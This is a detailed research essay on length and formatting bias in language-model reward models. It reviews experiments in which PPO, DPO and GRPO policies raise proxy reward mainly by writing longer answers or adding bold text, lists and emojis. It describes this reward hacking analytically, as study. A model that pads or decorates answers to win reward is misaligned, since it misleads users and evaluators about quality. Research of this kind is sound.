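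On this evidence, WebGPT's reward model fails test 5 in the same way as the imaginary model B from the leap-year example, since removing the reward for length left almost nothing useful. But adding mismatched answers to the data halved the correlation and left accuracy as high as before, so WebGPT's labels seem to contain a usable signal besides length that the balanced model failed to learn.

After balancing, the scores from RLCD's reward model still had a correlation of 0.62 with length, but the model also predicted 73.1% of the labels. Length alone could no longer produce that accuracy, so the scores must have depended on something besides length, which counts against test 3. Perhaps the model had learned to reward specific, cooperative content, and replies with more of it are longer. This is still only indirect evidence about quality, because RLCD's labels record which instruction produced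 a reply, and a reward model could detect an uncooperative tone without measuring how useful the reply is.

Stack gives the clearest evidence against a collapse, because the reward model had evidently learned something besides length that was worth optimising. Balancing removed the correlation, and accuracy stayed 12 points above chance. Singhal and colleagues then trained a policy against the balanced reward model. Its answers averaged 148 tokens, compared with 203 before reinforcement learning and 257 after standard PPO. A panel of simulated annotators, built from OpenAI models, preferred its answers to those of the standard policy 57% of the time. Such judges may favour long answers, which makes a win by much shorter ones more convincing.

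Quality improved after the reward for length was removed, which also seems to pass test 5. But the two-input model with a fixed KL budget predicted the same improvement without any collapse.

The other policies were less successful. On RLCD, balancing reduced the average length from 94 tokens to 82, and the policy won only 44% of comparisons with standard PPO. The added data helped on Stack, where the policy won 58% at almost the same length as standard PPO (256 tokens). On WebGPT it cut the average from 230 tokens to 139 with no significant change in preference (49%), so the extra 91 tokens had apparently contributed little. On RLCD, however, the policy trained with added data also won only 44%, and it averaged 112 tokens, more than standard PPO, even though its reward model had a weaker correlation with length. A reward model's correlation with length on sampled answers therefore doesn't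 reliably predict how long a trained policy's answers will be.

### Longer answers can carry more information

Hu and colleagues tested whether longer answers win because they contain more information. They split an answer's quality into two parts. *Desirability* covers qualities that don't depend on length, such as correctness, consistency and lack of toxicity. *Information mass* is the amount of information in the answer, which usually increases with length. They estimate it with a form of entropy computed from the text.

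GPT-4 compared altered answers with its own ordinary ones on the 805 instructions in AlpacaEval. Pasting the same answer three times tripled the length without adding information, and the result won less than half of the comparisons. Answers full of broad, unrelated detail did much worse than ordinary ones, even though their measured information was similar. A judge that favoured length alone would have preferred both kinds of altered answer.

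They also asked GPT-4 for answers in set length ranges and compared these with its ordinary answers, which averaged 364 words. The win rate was 20.7% for answers averaging 146 words, 62.6% at 541 words and 71.2% at 708, then fell to 67.0% at 913. From the shortest answers to the longest, the word count grew more than sixfold but the information measure rose by only about 26%, so most of the added words contributed little new information.

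Nine of the ten reward models that scored GPT-4's answers showed a similar effect, with scores rising more from concise to ordinary answers than from ordinary to detailed ones. These models may have been rewarding completeness, since extra length adds less of it once an answer covers the main points.

Still, the split between desirability and information is partly a matter of definition. Hu and colleagues attribute the decline at 913 words to lower desirability, such as poorer consistency, but that could explain almost any long answer's defeat. GPT-4 also wrote the answers, served as the opponent and judged the result. The experiments with pasted text and unrelated detail are good evidence that this judge didn't reward length alone, but they don't establish the same for a small reward model trained on imbalanced labels.

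Whether length is a legitimate feature to reward also depends on which other features are held fixed. Lamparth and colleagues define a feature as spurious if the expected true reward doesn't depend on it once the prompt and all the other listed features are known. If the list includes the amount of relevant information, length may well be spurious. If it doesn't, length stands in for that information and counts as relevant, so rewarding it can be reasonable.

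More labels of the same kind won't necessarily separate real preferences from spurious ones. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) studies how to do this by comparing labellers with different habits. Under its assumptions, a factor can be recognised as spurious if only some labellers respond to it. If every labeller responds to it, nothing in the data distinguishes it from a real preference. All labellers could easily share a liking for thorough-looking answers.

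### People and model judges

If the preference for longer answers came mainly from model judges, human judgements could be used to correct it. Hu and colleagues asked 25 technology professionals and researchers to make the same comparisons as GPT-4, with five people judging each part of the test set. The table shows the share of comparisons each kind of answer won against GPT-4's ordinary answers.

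| Model and instruction | People | GPT-4 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, concise | 10.8% | 16.0% |
| GPT-4, detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% |
| Llama 3 70B, concise | 5.7% | 11.1% |
| Llama 3 70B, detailed | 46.1% | 50.8% |
| Qwen1.5 72B, concise | 9.2% | 13.2% |
| Qwen1.5 72B, detailed | 45.5% | 42.7% |

In this experiment, people preferred detailed answers to concise ones even more strongly than the GPT-4 judge did. Asking GPT-4 for detail instead of brevity raised the win rate of its answers by 50.8 points among people and 49.9 points with the GPT-4 judge. The increases were 40.5 and 39.7 points for Llama, and 36.3 and 29.5 points for Qwen.

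A model judge can agree with people on average and still favour detail on questions where people find it tiresome. For example, when one instruction asked whether a tweet was offensive, GPT-4 preferred a discussion of nearly 600 words, while people preferred a much shorter answer.

Human preferences are also a limited standard. The participants saw two answers side by side and picked the one that addressed the question more accurately. They did not have to use the answer, and they could skim five extra paragraphs with little effort. Such a comparison can show that people find detailed answers more impressive without showing that those answers are more useful. Replacing model judges with people would therefore not necessarily remove length bias from a reward model.

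### Current reward models

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested four recent reward models and an older one, based on the DeBERTa network, that OpenAssistant released in 2023. Three of the recent models are from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, including the one that led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time, and the fourth is from the Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI).

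One test used school mathematics problems, each with a correct answer of about 171 words, a wrong answer of about 184 words and a verbose rewriting of the correct answer that averaged 477 words. It measured how often each model scored the original correct answer above the wrong one, and how often it did so for the verbose version. If verbosity made no difference, a model's accuracy would be the same for both versions.

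| Reward model | Correct answer, ordinary length | Correct answer, verbose | Correlation across RewardBench 2 | Correlation within a prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5% | 83.7% | 0.61 | 0.17 |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 0.37 | −0.06 |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 0.30 | 0.07 |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 0.47 | 0.09 |

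DeBERTa did not distinguish correct answers from wrong ones of similar length, but it usually scored the correct answer higher when that answer was much longer. On RewardBench 2, a general collection of prompts, its scores correlated strongly with length, but good answers scored only 0.005 higher on average than bad ones. This real reward model comes close to the imaginary model B.

The four recent models recognised correct answers at ordinary length far more often, and verbosity lowered their accuracy. Fein and colleagues attribute this to training data that developers had curated against verbosity. Some models penalised verbosity so heavily that they preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one. An 8-billion-parameter model rewrote the answers and may have made the explanations worse, which could also account for part of the decline.

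Most of the correlations in the last two columns are positive, which is compatible with this penalty. Longer answers in an ordinary collection may be longer because they contain more, while the verbose rewritings stretch a solution that was already complete. A reward model can score the first kind of longer answer higher and the second kind lower, so a positive correlation doesn't prove that padding raises the reward.

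Correlations between length and score across a whole benchmark can also mislead because they mix different prompts. Questions that call for long answers may receive higher scores in general, but that doesn't help predict which answer to a given question will win. In a separate test with 64 answers to each prompt, Fein and colleagues found that the five models' correlations, ignoring signs, averaged 0.32 when all the prompts were pooled but only 0.10 within a prompt. The smaller figure matters more for best-of-N and GRPO because they compare answers to the same prompt.

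*PIKA* (2025), a paper on synthetic training data, reports a pooled correlation of 0.31 between answer length and reward for 5,000 prompts with five answers each. The reward model preferred the longest of the five in 30.8% of cases, compared with 20% by chance, and the chosen answers were 7.5% longer than the rejected ones. Length had at most a modest influence on these choices.

These figures are far below the correlations of 0.55 to 0.72 from 2023, but much of the drop probably comes from differences in the prompts and in the model that wrote the answers. DeBERTa, which is itself from 2023, had a within-prompt correlation of only 0.17 in the newer test. The fairest comparison uses the same answers for old and new models. On RewardBench 2, the recent models had correlations of 0.27 to 0.47, compared with DeBERTa's 0.61, so the bias has shrunk on that measure but not disappeared. In the mathematics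 test it has reversed.

These results count against test 3 for the recent models at ordinary lengths, where correct answers beat wrong ones 75% to 85% of the time. The results are less clear for long answers. The AllenAI model's 56.2% could mean that it no longer distinguishes correct answers from wrong ones at 477 words, or that it still rewards correctness but a penalty for length outweighs that reward. Comparing correct and wrong answers that are both about 477 words long would separate the two explanations.

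## How much of the reward gained in training comes from length?

A reward model that favours length encourages a policy to write more, but most of the extra reward could still come from other changes. To measure how much comes from length, Singhal and colleagues started with a 7-billion-parameter Llama model that had undergone supervised fine-tuning. They trained it with PPO separately for WebGPT, Stack and RLCD, using a reward model for each dataset and generally running for 150 to 200 steps. They then compared the trained and starting models' answers to 500 held-out prompts per dataset.

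The average answer grew from 100 tokens to 230 on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD. The average reward also rose on all three, so the next step was to find out how much it would have risen if the answers had stayed the same length.

### Comparing answers of similar length

Singhal and colleagues sorted the answers into bins 20 tokens wide and compared the average reward before and after training within each bin. The *non-length reward gain* is the average of these differences, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. If bin $k$ holds $n_k$ answers from the two models together, and its average reward goes from $r_k$ to $r'_k$, then

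$$\text{non-length reward gain} = \frac{\sum_k n_k\,(r'_k - r_k)}{\sum_k n_k}.$$

Here is an invented example with two bins and 100 answers from each model.

| | Short answers | Long answers | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80, with reward 0 | 20, with reward 1 | 0.20 |
| After training | 20, with reward 0.1 | 80, with reward 1.1 | 0.90 |

The total gain is 0.70. Within each bin the reward rises by 0.10, so the non-length reward gain is 0.10, or 14% of the total. The other 0.60 comes from 60 of every 100 answers moving to the bin where answers earn one point more.

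The real figures vary a great deal between datasets. Each reward model has its own scale, so only the percentages are comparable.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total reward gain | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Non-length reward gain | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Share not due to length | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |
| The same share with a higher KL weight | 15.1% | 56.5% | 19.1% |

The last row comes from a second set of runs with a KL weight of 0.12 instead of 0.04. On WebGPT and Stack, standard PPO lengthened the answers so much that few bins contained answers from both models, which the comparison requires. The stronger penalty kept the lengths closer together.

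These runs also give a rough version of the KL test from the collapse model. Under collapse, a weaker penalty should increase length further without improving anything else, while under substitution both should rise. On WebGPT, lowering the KL weight from the higher setting to the standard one raised the part of the reward gain due to length from about 0.17 to 0.80, while the rest stayed at 0.02 to 0.03, which looks like collapse. On RLCD, the same change raised the length part from about 0.49 to 0.69 and the rest from about 0.12 to 0.25, which looks like substitution. The rest is still proxy reward, though, so it may not reflect quality.

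### Why Stack is different

Singhal and colleagues offer two explanations for Stack's much larger share. The starting model's answers were already close to the length limit, so the policy couldn't gain much by writing more. The reward for answering technical questions may also depend more on things other than length.

The length limit seems to have mattered a lot. Sampled answers were capped at 256 tokens, and the trained policy averaged 257 (presumably a small counting difference), so the cap must have cut off nearly all of its answers. Two of the three printed answers from this policy end mid-sentence. Length had therefore reached its maximum, yet more than half of the reward gain came from something else. If maximum length had been enough for a high reward regardless of what else the answer contained, as test 2 requires, PPO would have had little left to gain.

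It is much less clear whether the reward gain that didn't come from length came from better quality. In two of the three printed examples, the trained policy added bold headings that the starting model had not used. One of those two answers gives advice about the Android framework, although the question was about phones running Symbian.

### What the bins can't separate

The method counts any improvement that accompanies added length as a gain from length. In one of the printed WebGPT examples, the question is which of four mixtures a strong magnet will separate. The starting model chose paper cups and plastic cups. The trained model correctly chose iron nails and aluminium nails, then spent a long paragraph on the other options. If the reward model gave a higher reward for the correct answer, that part of the gain would still count as length if the other answers in the longer bin were equally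 good before training. The non-length share can therefore understate the role of quality.

The non-length gain can also overstate how much the answers improved, because it includes anything that raises the reward without moving an answer to a different length bin, such as formatting. It can even include small increases in length within a bin. On WebGPT, the length part of the gain is about 0.006 points per extra token (0.80 points over 130 tokens), so three or four more tokens per answer within each bin would produce the whole non-length gain of 0.02, which is effectively zero.

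Each length bin also mixes different prompts. The starting model's 200-token answers may come mostly from questions that call for long answers, while the trained model writes 200 tokens for nearly every question. Part of the difference between the models within a bin may therefore come from the questions, as with the pooled correlations between length and score.

The percentages are also approximate because Singhal and colleagues report different average rewards in their comparison of PPO versions. The total gains there are 0.70, 0.69 and 1.10 instead of 0.82, 0.89 and 0.94. I would not rely on the difference between 15% and 19%, but these discrepancies are too small to cast doubt on the contrast between WebGPT and Stack.

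### A reward for length alone

If length supplies so much of the reward, PPO might produce similar results without a reward model. Singhal and colleagues tested this with a reward that depends only on the number of tokens in the answer and a target length $L$:

$$r(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{len}(y)}{L} - 1\right|.$$

The target length was 156 tokens on WebGPT, 250 on Stack and 120 on RLCD. An answer of exactly the target length gets a reward of 1, an answer half as long gets 0.5, and an answer twice as long gets 0, regardless of content.

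They also tried this reward without a KL penalty, and a simpler method that samples eight answers from the starting model and keeps the longest. The table gives each method's win rate against the starting model, according to the panel of simulated annotators, with the average length in brackets.

| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the learned reward | 58% (230 tokens) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
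| PPO with the length-only reward | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| The same without a KL penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of eight samples | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

With 500 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about two percentage points, so the win rates in the first two rows are practically the same. On this measure, using thousands of preference labels worked no better than using a target length.

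The length-only policy also beat the longest of eight samples on WebGPT and RLCD, even though its answers were shorter, so something other than length must have improved. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty caused the improvement. Repetitive or broken text is very unlikely under the starting model, so a policy trained to write more while staying close to that model may do it by adding description. The runs without a penalty fit this explanation, since their answers on RLCD were much longer and hardly better than the starting model's.

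The idea explains the longest-of-eight result less well, because those answers come straight from the starting model and choosing one of eight moves the distribution by a KL divergence of only about 1.2. A more likely problem is that the longest of eight is often one where the model rambled or failed to stop, whereas PPO can lengthen the typical answer. PPO may also have made the model's word choices less random, which could improve its answers regardless of the reward. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these possibilities.

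The simulated annotators may themselves favour length, as Singhal and colleagues acknowledge. If so, the length-only policy could win 56% to 64% of comparisons without writing better answers, and its success would be evidence more about the annotators than about the learned reward. Length bias can't explain every result, because the longest-of-eight answers on WebGPT were longer than the length-only policy's and did worse. But it could account for a good part of the apparent improvement in both policies. Equal win rates against a third model also don't mean that the two policies are equally good, because they may win on different questions.

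The results on Stack make it hard to read the non-length gain as quality. The non-length share of the learned reward was largest there, yet all four methods scored between 57% and 59%, and all four wrote close to the limit. One policy earned an extra 0.48 points of reward, but the annotators did not prefer it more often.

The length-only reward is also a useful check on the five tests. It passes test 3 by construction, because the quality of an answer can't affect its score. Under test 4, we would expect quality to stall or fall, but the win rate rose. An improvement in judged quality during PPO is therefore weak evidence that a reward model still rewards quality, because a reward with no information about quality can produce the same improvement, at least with this judge.

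### Changes to PPO

Singhal and colleagues tried four ways of discouraging length within PPO, leaving the reward models as they were:

- They tripled the KL weight to 0.12. Larger values stopped the training from converging.
- They omitted long outputs. When an answer exceeded a threshold, set 24 tokens above the starting model's approximate average, they replaced it with another answer from the batch, so that no update would encourage it.
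- They rescaled rewards by subtracting a moving average and dividing by a moving standard deviation. Other researchers use this to steady the training.
- They added a length penalty, using the reward $r + \sigma(1 - \text{len}/N)$, where $\sigma$ is the moving standard deviation of the reward and $N$ is roughly the starting model's average length. On WebGPT, where $N$ was 100, a 150-token answer lost half a standard deviation and a 50-token answer gained as much.

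The win rates in the next table are against standard PPO, so 50% means no difference. "Failed" means the reward did not rise during training.

| Version | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 42% (100 tokens) | 42% (203) | 37% (59) |
| Higher KL weight | 45% (120) | 45% (250) | 43% (97) |
| Long outputs omitted | 48% (127) | Failed | Failed |
| Reward scaling | 49% (128) | 46% (249) | 41% (82) |
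| Length penalty | Failed | Failed | 44% (72) |

All eight runs that converged produced longer answers than the starting model, and all eight received less reward than standard PPO. But on WebGPT, two of them came within two points of standard PPO in the annotators' judgement while using about 100 fewer tokens. Most of the extra length there evidently raised the reward but did very little to improve the answers.

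Reward scaling on WebGPT kept 0.40 of the 0.70-point gain with only 28 extra tokens instead of 130. Length still accounted for most of the gains when Singhal and colleagues repeated the bin analysis on these runs. The policy therefore probably kept so much of the gain because the first extra tokens added more reward than later ones, rather than because it had found better ways to earn reward.

The four failures are harder to interpret. Singhal and colleagues see them as further evidence that PPO depends on length, since the policy fails to increase its reward in other ways when it can't use length. If that is right, these runs fail test 5, because ruling out the extreme setting did not make quality start improving again. A reward model that rewards almost nothing besides length, like the imaginary model B, would produce this result.

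However, the training procedure could also cause these failures. Replacing long answers leaves PPO with fewer useful examples, and stricter versions of the constraints generally made convergence worse. Stack's reward model could also clearly support improvements other than length, since training on length-balanced data had produced a policy with shorter and better-liked answers. PPO with a length penalty didn't achieve that improvement on Stack, so a failed run can't establish that a reward model doesn't reward quality.

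### Length growth under DPO

DPO doesn't use a separate reward model, but it also lengthens answers. When Singhal and colleagues trained with DPO on the same three datasets, the average answer grew from 100 tokens to 164 on WebGPT, from 203 to 248 on Stack and from 59 to 68 on RLCD.

In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) examined where the extra length comes from. They used DPO to train the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues, and on human-ranked summaries of Reddit posts. Preferred answers in these datasets are only slightly longer than rejected ones (79.6 tokens against 75.7 in the dialogues, and 37.9 against 35.2 in the summaries). But the trained models wrote answers about twice as long on average, and a weaker KL penalty made the answers longer still.

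The policies had extrapolated beyond their training data. Park and colleagues regressed the implicit reward, $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, on answer length. They found little or no relationship on answers from the training data, but on answers that the trained policies wrote themselves, length explained 30% to 46% of the variation in implicit reward.

Some of that relationship would appear in any policy that differs from its starting model. The implicit reward of an answer is a sum over its tokens, and when a policy writes the answer itself, it tends to give each token a higher probability than the starting model does. If each token adds 0.05 on average, a 100-token answer scores 5 and a 200-token one scores 10 (before multiplying by $\beta$). A policy trained only to write in French would show the same pattern. The regression is therefore weaker evidence of a learned bias towards length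 than it first appears, although the answers did double in length.

Park and colleagues also followed one run on the dialogues for two passes through the data. Within the first 10% of the first pass, the answers grew to almost twice their starting length and the win rate, as judged by GPT-4, peaked. After that, only length and KL divergence kept rising. This matches test 4's prediction that quality stalls while the metric still has room to improve.

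They compared the standard run with one whose loss included a length penalty. The penalized run's answers barely grew at first, and its win rate rose steadily. By the end it had a higher win rate than the standard run, with almost half the length and less than 40% of the KL divergence. The lower KL divergence rules out the explanation from the two-input model, where blocking length can help by freeing part of a fixed KL budget. Perhaps DPO's early updates used up the easiest way of separating the pairs, or perhaps much longer answers were worse, as in the model with a negative correlation.

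With the length penalty in place, Park and colleagues weakened the KL penalty until the answers were as long as those from a standard run with a strong KL penalty. The win rates were then close to 20% higher on the dialogues and 15% higher on the summaries. At equal average length, moving further from the starting model made the answers better, so the preference data must have contained a signal about quality that DPO could use.

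*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* reports results for three sizes of Pythia model, trained with DPO and two related losses at seven strengths of KL penalty. As the KL divergence grew, the win rate on Reddit summaries rose and then fell. With a weak KL penalty, most runs peaked after a quarter of the data. Adding a length penalty did not remove the decline and may have made it worse, so length can't be the only feature these policies over-optimised.

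In the same experiments, length explained more of the implicit reward in the smallest model, with one billion parameters, than in the larger ones, and more at small KL budgets than at large ones. Dependence on length therefore weakened as optimisation continued, whereas a policy heading into collapse should depend more and more on one factor. The models may have used length first because it was easy, then other features. Those later features did not necessarily improve the summaries, since the win rate eventually fell.

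### Newer reward models

The experiments on WebGPT, Stack and RLCD date from 2023. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026), a paper on vision-language models, still cites the result with the length-only reward as the cleanest precedent for an apparent gain in quality that is mostly a gain in length. It also notes that all the evidence for such gains comes from chat models.

*Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) describes a newer way to divide the reward that avoids mixing prompts. For each prompt, it measures reward and length in standard deviations from the average of the starting model's answers. It then fits a straight line relating reward to length in the trained model's answers and subtracts the length part. Suppose the trained answers score 1.5 standard deviations above the starting average and are 2 standard deviations longer, and the line has a slope of 0.5. Length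 then accounts for 1.0 of the 1.5 gain, so the non-length share is one third. Like the bins, this correction also removes the reward for useful content if longer answers contain more of it.

Results with current models differ in both directions from the WebGPT result. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), ordinary GRPO doubled the length of Qwen3-8B's answers. A version that rescales rewards to discourage length raised the score on Arena-Hard-Auto, a chat benchmark, from 77.2 to 92.8, while length barely changed, from 1,171 to 1,178 tokens. Nearly all of that improvement must have come from something other than longer answers. The answers grew and then shrank during training, so some of the words added during the early gains were apparently unnecessary.

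Lamparth and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO against one of the recent Skywork reward models. Without a length penalty, the Llama model's answers averaged 204 tokens, and its accuracy on the factual questions in TriviaQA was 0.56, the same as before training. Training against the reward model evidently didn't push factual accuracy towards its floor. The answers may have improved in ways that TriviaQA doesn't measure.

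A reward model can also look sound before training but show length bias once a policy starts to optimise it. *MiniMax-M1* (2025), a report on a large reasoning model, describes using language models as reward models, which tended to favour long answers. The developers varied the lengths in their training data, added adversarial examples and changed the architecture. These measures often failed to prevent length bias during reinforcement learning, so the developers monitored the policy as it trained and recalibrated the reward model whenever length started to grow out of control. Park and colleagues had similarly found that with DPO the bias hardly showed on the training data but appeared in the policy's own answers.

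### Was quality ignored or just little used?

On WebGPT, about 98% of the reward gain came from length. The share was the same in the two-input model, which still rewarded quality. A share this high means the policy gained little reward from quality, but better answers might still have scored higher.

WebGPT's reward model was about six percentage points more accurate at predicting the labels than a rule of always choosing the longer answer, so it had learned at least something besides length. This small advantage was measured on the answers in the dataset, which average 169 tokens. The policy's answers averaged 230 tokens, and the reward model may have been even less able to tell good answers from bad ones at that length.

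Test 4 is no easier to settle. The trained policies beat their starting models on all three datasets, so judged quality did not fall to its floor, but policies trained with the length-only reward did too, even though that reward contains no information about quality. A judge without a preference for length would help. Test 3 would require checking whether the reward model scores good WebGPT answers above bad ones in pairs where both answers are about 230 tokens long.

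## Do lists, bold text and emojis behave like length?

Writing more is only one easy way for a model to raise its reward. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) was the first broad study of the others. It covered seven patterns: length, bold text, lists, emojis, exclamation marks, links and affirmative openings such as "Sure".

The test for each pattern other than length used 200 answers that contained the pattern. Each pair consisted of one of these answers and a copy with the same content but without the pattern. GPT-4 Turbo and several open preference models then judged the pairs. The table shows how often the version with the pattern won, counting a tie as half a win. A judge with no preference would score 50%.

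| Judge | Bold | List | Emoji | Exclamation mark | Link | Affirmative opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5% | 75.8% | 86.8% | 80.5% | 87.3% | 88.8% |
| Skywork-Critic | 99.3% | 88.8% | 97.3% | 77.8% | 75.0% | 85.0% |
| Pairwise model | 97.0% | 93.5% | 70.5% | 64.3% | 84.8% | 47.8% |
| FsfairX | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15.0% | 28.5% | 64.5% | 59.5% |
| OffsetBias | 77.5% | 84.0% | 28.0% | 38.0% | 62.0% | 30.5% |
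| ArmoRM | 98.0% | 50.5% | 55.0% | 34.5% | 27.0% | 28.5% |

All six judges favoured bold text, but their results for emojis varied widely. OffsetBias, a version of FsfairX retrained to remove other biases, favoured bold text less often than FsfairX did, but lists more often. GPT-4's figure for lists may be a little high, because the more detailed counts imply 71%.

These percentages measure how consistent a preference is, not how strong. When two answers are otherwise identical, even a tiny bonus for formatting decides which one scores higher. A reward model could score the bold version higher 98% of the time and still rank any correct answer above any wrong one.

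Zhang and colleagues also give two examples in which formatting reversed GPT-4's preference. GPT-4 ranked answer B above answer A, but ranked A above B once A had bold text (and, in one example, a numbered list). In at least one example, the answers differed little in quality, as both gave the correct length for a building's shadow. The two examples were hand-picked, so they don't show how often such reversals happen.

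### Do people like lists too?

Zhang and colleagues compared preferred and rejected answers in about 50,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between the answers of two models. Preferred answers were longer (192 words against 160) and more often contained an exclamation mark (18.5% against 15.8%). The researchers conclude that people also favour bold text, lists and an affirmative tone, though less than GPT-4 does, and don't share its preference for emojis and links. But they did not show people their edited pairs, so the votes don't separate the effect of formatting from that of quality. Stronger models may write better answers and also format them more.

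*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compared human and model preferences in a controlled test of five features. A language model rewrote answers with more of one feature, then rewrote them again without it, so both versions had passed through the same process. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. Preference models chose the version with a list 89.5% of the time, yet reward models disagreed with the human majority in only about 15% of these pairs, the lowest rate for any feature. For jargon and vagueness, the rate was above 50%.

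Reward models and most people therefore both prefer lists, at least when people compare two answers side by side. In a sample of 2,500 pairs from the reward models' training data, labellers chose the structured answer 65.5% of the time when only one of the two had a list. If a reward model learned only this preference, the Bradley–Terry formula would give the structured answer a lead of $\ln(0.655/0.345)$, or about 0.64 points. The same calculation for length on WebGPT gave only 0.23.

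### A few hundred pairs are enough

A reward model can also learn a strong format preference from very little data. Zhang and colleagues started with about 71,600 preference pairs and deleted those containing bold text or lists. They then added a few pairs that differed only in this formatting and labelled the formatted version as better. The table shows how often the resulting reward models chose the formatted version.

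| Biased pairs added | Bold version wins | List version wins |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | not tested | 79.5% |

A share of 0.7% is at most about 500 pairs. So few pairs can have such a large effect because no others in the filtered data contained the pattern, so no examples counteracted the bonus. By contrast, the two answers in almost every pair differ in length, and many of those pairs favour the shorter one. Ordinary datasets are also vulnerable because bold text appears in fewer than 2% of responses, so its bonus depends on few examples.

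### From the reward model to the policy

Zhang and colleagues next used a reward model biased towards bold text and lists for best-of-N sampling. As N grew, the share of selected answers with bold text rose from 42.8% to 51.9%, and the share with lists from 57.1% to 64.4%. These increases are modest. If bold text were equally likely on every prompt and answers with it were always selected over those without, two samples would already have raised its share from 42.8% to 67%. Either the policy uses bold text on some prompts and almost never on others, or the selection usually depended on something else in the answers.

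Training had a larger effect. Offline DPO used the starting model's answers to 60,000 prompts. Online iterative DPO split the same prompts into three rounds and sampled new answers from the updated policy in each round. The last row of the table below is for another group's model, which was trained with a reward model that nobody had deliberately biased.

| Policy | Answers with bold text | Answers with lists | Win rate on AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | Accuracy on GSM8K |
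|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.4% | 27.0% | 10.2% | 76.9% |
| Offline DPO | 4.2% | 44.8% | 21.4% | 79.4% |
| Online iterative DPO | 26.9% | 55.6% | 33.1% | 80.5% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% | 28.8% | 73.6% |
| Online iterative DPO, ordinary reward model | 41.5% | 48.7% | 31.3% | 82.1% |

After its first round of 20,000 prompts, the online policy already used about as much formatting as the offline policy did after all 60,000. Later rounds could increase formatting further because the reward model was choosing among answers that already contained more of it. Training with the ordinary reward model produced even more bold text than training with the biased one, so the experiment did not exaggerate what normal training can do.

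For test 4, accuracy on GSM8K (school mathematics problems) is more informative than the win rate, because GPT-4 judges AlpacaEval and is itself biased toward bold text and lists. Accuracy rose by 3.6 points with online DPO and fell by 3.3 points with PPO. Neither change resembles a fall to the floor.

### Averaging several reward models

If each reward model had its own arbitrary bias toward some format, averaging the scores of several models would cancel much of that bias. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested such averaging. They pretrained the language model T5 five times with different random seeds, turned each copy into a reward model, and averaged the five scores.

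Averaging helped overall. With best-of-N sampling on Reddit posts, the summaries the ensemble chose beat the starting model's 90% of the time, compared with 85.3% for a typical single reward model. Ensembles whose members shared the same pretraining reached 87.3%. The judge was a larger reward model trained on the same preference data, so it may have shared some of the smaller models' errors.

But averaging did not stop the policies from overusing lists. In the preference data for assistant dialogues, about 8% of answers contained lists. After reinforcement learning, the share was about 50% for three of the five members and for the ensemble. Lists were about equally common among preferred and rejected answers, so a simple imbalance in the labels can't explain the increase. Perhaps lists accompanied something labellers liked, such as thoroughness.

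Averaging several reward models doesn't remove a bonus for lists that they all share. Suppose that quality, the shared bonus and each model's own errors contribute variances of 1, 1 and 2 to its scores. The bonus then accounts for a quarter of the variance. Averaging five models reduces the variance from their separate errors to 0.4 but leaves the bonus intact, so its share rises to 42%. Quality's share also rises to 42%, so the ensemble can choose better answers and still reward lists. Subtracting a penalty for disagreement doesn't help either when the models agree on the bonus.

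Length behaved the same way. Under the ensemble, policies trained on summary preferences wrote summaries about twice as long and copied more from the original post. Policies trained only for factual consistency instead wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers, presumably because a vague summary contains less that could be wrong. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensemble members score borderline answers differently but can extrapolate in the same wrong direction far from the training data. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes ensembles that use fewer computing resources by sharing one network or averaging its weights. Their members have even more in common, so these ensembles seem unlikely to do better against shared errors.

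### What happens when every answer has a list?

An answer can always be longer, but it can't contain a list more than once in the yes-or-no sense. A format feature therefore saturates when every answer has it. To see what this does to training, let $p_0$ be the share of the starting model's answers that contain a list and $b$ the bonus for one. If lists are independent of quality, the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective gives a new share of

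$$p = \frac{p_0\, e^{b/\beta}}{1 - p_0 + p_0\, e^{b/\beta}}, \qquad \frac{dp}{d(1/\beta)} = b\,p(1-p).$$

The second formula gives the rate at which the share of answers with a list rises as the KL penalty weakens. The rate is highest when half the answers have a list and approaches zero as the share nears 100%. In the two-input model, length keeps growing at the same rate however weak the penalty gets.

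Here is an example with $p_0 = 0.25$ and $b = 1$. Quality earns 1 point per unit, and its variance across the starting model's answers is 0.1.

| $1/\beta$ | Answers with a list | Reward gained from lists | Reward gained from quality | Quality's share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 0.23 | 0.10 | 31% |
| 2 | 71% | 0.46 | 0.20 | 30% |
| 4 | 95% | 0.70 | 0.40 | 36% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 0.75 | 1.00 | 57% |

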